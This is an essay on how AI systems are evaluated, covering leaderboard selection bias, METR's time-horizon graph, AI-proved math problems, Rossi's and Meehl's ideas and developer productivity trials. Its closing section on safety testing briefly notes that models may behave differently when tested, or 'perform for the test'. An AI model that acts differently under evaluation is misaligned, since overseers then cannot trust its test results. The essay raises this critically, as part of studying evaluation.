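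The operators rejected much of the paper. Ion Stoica, a co-founder and Berkeley professor, said it contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators said that a company that submits fewer variants than its rivals isn't being treated unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't use. The first point is a reply to the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is inflated even if every company may submit 27. The second is a reasonable argument against publishing every score, but the Arena could still publish how many variants a company tried, so that readers could discount the winning score. It could also adopt the paper's suggested cap of three variants at a time, since the top score among three equally good variants is on average only 0.85 standard deviations too high.

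### Coding agents and human time

Recht is most dismissive about attempts to measure coding agents, models that write and run code on their own. He writes that "nonprofits funded by the same dirty money" as AI companies might claim to measure these agents with the objective statistics "of yore", but that coders' experience and "managers' fever dreams" determine what an agent is worth. He names no organisation. The obvious candidate is METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley whose graph of AI progress is probably the best known in the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

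The graph shows each model's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a form of average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. A model then tries each task six times, a program scores the results, and METR fits a curve for the probability *p* of success on a task that takes people time *t*:

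$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a model should succeed on 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

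METR's time-horizon measurement is much closer to the dataset testing that Recht defends than to a bar exam. The tasks and scoring are fixed, and METR publishes its results and analysis code, though it keeps some tasks private. Two statisticians at Recht's university used this material to rework the estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore means much less than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both look the same on the graph. They did not challenge the exponential growth. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the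 human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Because critics can check the calculations, Recht's remark about funding carries less weight.

His doubts about how to interpret the numbers are better founded, and METR shares many of them. In January 2026 it published a list of limitations by one of the original study's main authors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained, while real projects depend on colleagues and background knowledge. A model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks can't necessarily take over four-hour jobs, because some of them need a success rate of 98% or more. The author still stood by the long-run trend, in which horizons double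 every six to seven months.

By then the suite was running out of hard tasks, even though METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought that prediction too cautious.

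METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

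In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from that index, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the index-based horizons are extrapolations, the comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts built on METR's graph than against METR's measurements.

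Recht is right that a company can't learn from a time horizon what an agent is worth to it. But METR mainly set out to measure a growth rate, and coders' impressions could hardly have produced one that anyone could recalculate.

### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss than any exam score. In February, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions with their models. Mathematicians had chosen the questions as unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the summer, OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, and that OpenAI published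 versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Contamination can't account for those ten proofs, because no answers existed to leak. Judging them also doesn't require assuming that a test made for people works for models, since a proof is correct whoever wrote it. In his March post on Shalizi, published before OpenAI's proofs, Recht calls generative AI the mechanisation of "all of our traditions" and says that language models reproduce the regularities in their training data. He doesn't say that such a system can't prove new theorems, and mathematicians do work within traditions. But if reproducing regularities includes solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for a decade, his description sets hardly any limit on what a model can do.

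We can't tell from the ten proofs how often the model succeeds because, as Willison points out, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. A model that solved ten problems in 20 attempts would be far more reliable than one that needed 1,000, and 1,000 attempts at that price would cost only $2 million. This is the same selection problem as on the Arena, but it does less damage here. The best of 27 Arena ratings is partly luck, whereas a false proof doesn't become true because the model tried many times. The ten problems are still solved, even if leaving out the failures can exaggerate the model's success rate.

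First Proof is better evidence about the success rate because the mathematicians fixed the questions beforehand. But even if the ten questions had been drawn at random, six successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The questions were not randomly drawn from any defined range, and the total combines the work of several entrants.

METR's November results suggest that the proofs are not yet the sign of general ability in models that they would be in a person. The models did much better on tasks with checkable answers than on designing an evaluation METR's researchers would want to use. A mathematician who settled a decade-old problem could probably also say which problem to attack next and whether a colleague's plan was any good.

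## What would a valid evaluation require?

Recht and Deborah Raji adapted the definition of evaluation for their 2025 course from Peter Rossi, an American sociologist and a leading expert on whether social programmes work. According to *Benchmarking Culture*, their version defines evaluation as comparing a system's performance with people's "articulated expectations".

Raji had long been interested in how such expectations fail. In 2021, Liao, Taori, Raji and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers for *Are We Learning Yet?* and found that advances in machine learning often disappeared under scrutiny or applied less widely than researchers had hoped. In *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, a January 2025 talk at the University of Toronto, Raji asked what it means for machine learning to work at all and stressed how hard it is to anticipate a model's behaviour once many people rely on it.

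The word "articulated" matters because somebody has to say what the system is supposed to do. Suppose a company with 200 programmers is considering a coding assistant that cuts the time a routine fix takes by a fifth. The assistant falls short if the vendor promised to halve that time, but exceeds expectations if the vendor promised to cut it by a tenth. The definition also leaves out how the programmers would have done without the assistant, which is what the buyer most needs to know. Rossi's work was largely about that comparison.

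### Rossi's metallic laws

Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, summarized two decades of research in a set of half-serious laws named after metals of varying durability. The Iron Law is that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. Net impact is the difference between what happened to the people in the programme and what would have happened to them without it. The Stainless Steel Law is that better-designed studies are more likely to find no effect. The Brass Law is that programmes meant to change individuals are especially likely to fail, and the Zinc Law is that evaluators only get to study programmes that are likely to fail.

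Rossi thought the Stainless Steel Law would hold up better than the Iron Law. People who sign up for job training may be those who would have found work anyway, and administrators may choose applicants who are already doing well. A randomised experiment removes this advantage, and the apparent benefit often disappears with it. Our company would make the same mistake if it gave the assistant to its keenest programmers and compared them with everyone else.

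The laws have plenty of exceptions, and Rossi called the iron "somewhat spongy". For example, Medicare and old-age pensions dramatically improved the lives of older Americans, and people who had psychotherapy ended up about a third of a standard deviation better off than people who didn't. Nobody can verify the Zinc Law, because only an evaluation can show that a programme works. But Rossi pointed out that nobody had rigorously evaluated social security payments, because everyone already knew that they raised retired people's incomes. Managers who are equally sure that a coding assistant helps probably won't run a trial.

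Rossi conceded that researchers ordinarily can't evaluate a programme rigorously if it keeps changing, because nobody can define the treatment. This is awkward for anyone testing AI, since coding assistants, for example, change every few months.

### From fairness to optimisation

Recht calls the move from fairness to optimisation an "inevitable bureaucratic collapse", though each step would look reasonable to the company. Its programmers, managers and security staff want different things from the assistant, so the evaluator looks for a measure that none of them can call biased, such as the hours between opening a ticket (a request for a fix) and closing it. One ticket is little evidence, and the programmers work on everything from payments to the website, so the evaluator collects hundreds of tickets and reports the average. Once the average is the official measure, the vendor can improve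 it by tuning the assistant to close tickets fast, and the programmers can improve it by splitting their work into smaller tickets.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out why statistical methods then win. The paper is about Paul Meehl, a psychologist who asked in 1954 whether experts or simple statistical rules better predict things like whether a prisoner will reoffend. Meehl gave both the same data, allowed only a few possible answers, and judged them by their average score over *N* people:

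$$S_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}S(p_i,y_i)$$

Here *p* is the prediction, *y* is what happened, and *S* is a scoring rule chosen in advance. We can find the best predictions by sorting the cases into groups with identical data. The data give no grounds for treating two members of a group differently, so the best prediction for each group depends only on how often each outcome occurs in it. If the future resembles the past, we can learn those rates by counting past cases.

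Suppose our company has to decide which AI-written changes to accept without further review. Of 100 past changes that were small and passed the automatic tests, 90 caused no trouble. If the score is the share of correct decisions, the best rule is to accept every such change, which will be right 90% of the time. A reviewer who blocks a fifth of them on a hunch unrelated to the outcome will be right only 74% of the time. To beat the rule, the reviewer needs knowledge that isn't in the data, and more than half of the changes they block must be bad, even though only 10% of such changes are.

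Meehl knew that experts sometimes have relevant knowledge that a statistical table lacks. In his example, the table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but a person would notice that the professor has just broken a leg. Recht writes that "the game is up" once Meehl insists on checking such insights by their average success too.

The choice of score matters as much as the data. Suppose one change in ten is bad, accepting a bad change takes 20 hours to repair, and blocking a good one wastes one hour. Accepting everything then loses two hours per change on average, while blocking everything loses 0.9. The best rule is now to block every change, even though the code is the same. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the rules of evaluation implicitly determine the best procedure.

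Recht's claim that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" is a little too strong. The mathematics applies only to people who have nothing but the recorded data, and it assumes the true rates are known. Whether experts know enough beyond the data to beat the rules is an empirical question, and the evidence Recht collects for the rules is impressive. In a review of 136 predictions, statistical rules beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46%, were roughly level in 48%, and were substantially worse in fewer than 6%. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess did about as well as two prison psychiatrists by adding up 21 yes-or-no facts about each prisoner.

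The result also covers less than the company's whole decision, because Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and designing software is mostly open-ended. The collapse isn't inevitable either. The company can refuse to average some things, for instance by rejecting any assistant that leaks customer data, however many hours it saves. Recht's paper mentions hard thresholds, such as the income limit for a tax credit, as rules that involve no statistical prediction. But such a threshold doesn't help the company choose between two assistants that both pass, and there the temptation to average is strong. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, describes the effect on developers, who have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to decide which scores are worth raising.

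### Conditions for trusting a score

One remedy is to keep the numbers and be stricter about what people conclude from them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow their method from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify the step from a questionnaire to something like intelligence. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same test can therefore support one conclusion and fail to support another. In their notation,

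$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

where *M(F)* is the measured performance of a set of models, *I* is the conclusion, and *A* stands for all the assumptions needed to get from one to the other. An evaluator should state the conclusion, list the assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and then cut the conclusion down to what the evidence supports.

For the narrowest conclusion, that a model will do about as well on new cases from the same source, the assumptions are close to those behind Hoeffding's inequality. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these internal validity. Broader conclusions need more:

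| Condition | What has to hold | What the company should check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The test cases are independent draws from one source, there are enough of them, and the models are independent of them | Did the model see the answers in training? |
| Content validity | The test represents the task named in the conclusion | Does it include work on old, badly documented code? |
| External validity | The result holds outside the conditions of the test | Does the model do as well in other programming languages? |
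| Consequential validity | Scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on them | Does a higher score mean less work for the company? |
| Auxiliary validity | Nothing else explains the result | Did the model fail because the test was faulty? |

The last condition applies to Hardt and Recht's suggestion that the lives of children in fragile families may be inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply, in effect, that researchers must rule out the technical explanations before concluding this.

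A further threat to comparisons between people and models is differential item functioning, which is listed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*. This means a question is harder for one group of test takers than for another group of equal ability. For example, a bar exam question that depends on remembering a rule may be much easier for a language model than for a lawyer who is just as good at legal reasoning.

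For the company, "this model solves 80% of the benchmark's tasks" might support "it will probably fix most small bugs in our Python code". It wouldn't support "our programmers will finish sooner", because that also depends on how long they spend writing instructions and checking the results. A general claim such as "this model understands language" is even harder to support, because nobody has defined the task well enough to check whether the test represents it. The framework is good for identifying missing evidence, but someone still has to pay for the studies that would provide it, and a developer has little reason to do so if the model already sells on its score.

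### Hardt's case for repair

Moritz Hardt, Recht's co-author, defends benchmarks for a narrower purpose, which is ranking models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* came out in October 2026. In an essay with the same title, he accepts nearly all the standard complaints about benchmarks and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The rebuilt ImageNet test had already shown that models can keep their ranking when their scores fall. A dataset called ImageNot tested whether rankings also hold on very different data. It contains noisy pictures from the web and was designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from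 scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes the same distinction. It compares a benchmark used to rank models to a compass, and one used to establish a level of performance to a certificate. A compass is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs. Our company could use one to pick which assistant to try, but would need something like a certificate to know whether any is worth buying.

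Hardt concedes that language models have made benchmark rankings less reliable too, since a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. His remedy, proposed in *Training on the Test Task*, is to give every model the same practice before scoring it. When researchers tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, the rankings agreed significantly better across all the benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence for Hardt's programme. However, the remedy requires access to fine-tune every model, and it measures how good a model could become with practice, while customers usually buy the model as it is.

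Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem, which Hardt compares to voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that lose to both on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging raw scores would avoid this, but then somebody has to decide how many points in chemistry are worth one in coding. Hardt says there is no perfect solution, and that more varied tasks make a ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for generalist evaluation because it depends on variety.

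He is more pessimistic about what happens when models outdo the people who grade them. Other models can act as judges, but they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this using a few human judgements, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Another popular idea is to make a benchmark harder as models improve, but Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. The repair is therefore partial, and it works best where the task is narrow and someone can still recognise a right answer.

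### Judgement by users and their wallets

In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht predicts that generative AI products "will be evaluated with our wallets" and that no leaderboard will help. He doesn't say people will judge the products well, but it matters whether they do, because companies hardly need the statistics if users can tell what helps them.

METR ran the best-known test of this, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, and randomly assigned each of their 246 real tasks to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tools made tasks take 19% longer.

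By the course's definition, this is a large gap between expectation and performance, and the developers didn't notice it. It is also a good example of the Stainless Steel Law, because the same 16 developers would have reported a clear benefit in a survey. In *Against Vibes*, Bowman (2026) complains that people promoting these tools in schools and workplaces often offer no better evidence than a feeling of being more productive. The trial strongly supports his complaint, but the evidence is limited. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to experienced people working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025.

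METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to update the result, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both intervals include no effect (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers than before refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held some tasks back for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

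Leaving out a few tasks like that can change the estimate a lot. If AI saves 4% of the time on each of nine tasks and 90% on the tenth, the average saving is about 13%, but a study that omits the tenth task will report 4%. In Rossi's examples, selection made programmes look better than they were, but here it probably made AI look worse. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's data. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. Developers may therefore be fairly good at telling which tasks suit AI, even if they are bad at estimating how much time it saves.

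The refusals are also the kind of evidence Recht has in mind. METR offered $50 an hour, and some developers turned it down. That shows they valued the tools, though the lower pay (the first study offered $150) probably contributed to their decision. It doesn't show that the tools saved time. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, but developers may reasonably enjoy working with AI more even when it takes longer. Completion time doesn't measure that benefit or differences in code quality.

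Our company is in a better position than METR because it can decide who takes part. It could choose 100 of its programmers at random, give them the assistant for three months, and compare all the work of both groups, including later repairs. There would still be some doubt about the baseline. In a comment that Willison quotes, a co-author of the first trial points out that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the tools look more useful even if they hadn't improved. Even so, the company would learn much more from such a trial than from a leaderboard or a satisfaction survey. Rossi made a similar argument to critics who wanted to replace experiments with softer methods. He agreed that numbers could be wooden, but thought the proposed alternatives had the same validity problems, which were mostly ignored.

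### What sales cannot reveal

Developers have to choose between versions of a model long before anyone can buy one, so spending can't guide those choices. In his lecture in the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert teaches students to base every training decision on benchmark numbers, from the mix of data to the version that ships. Recht's remark about wallets gives these developers no alternative to benchmarks.

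The more serious objection is about safety, which *Benchmarking Culture* doesn't discuss. A model's ability to help someone break into a hospital's computers may never hurt its sales, because the customer who wants that ability is satisfied and the hospital isn't a customer. Any market penalty would come after the damage, so somebody has to test for such abilities before release. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* considers tests for malicious use as well as for ordinary performance.

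Recht's own rule about negative claims applies to these tests. "This model can't help with an attack" has the same form as "Y is not predictable from X", and one clever user can refute it. If testers try 300 times and fail every time, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. These figures also assume that attackers use the same methods as the testers. The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026) warns that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". A dangerous result is therefore much more informative than a reassuring one, so the tests are worth running even though passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

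*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that the law should require evaluation to continue while a system is in use, because static benchmarks and short trials reveal little about its effects in the world. Ongoing evaluation fits the course's definition well, since actual performance includes whatever happens after the sale. It would also catch some harms that testers missed. But it can't replace testing before release, especially for open-weight models, because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
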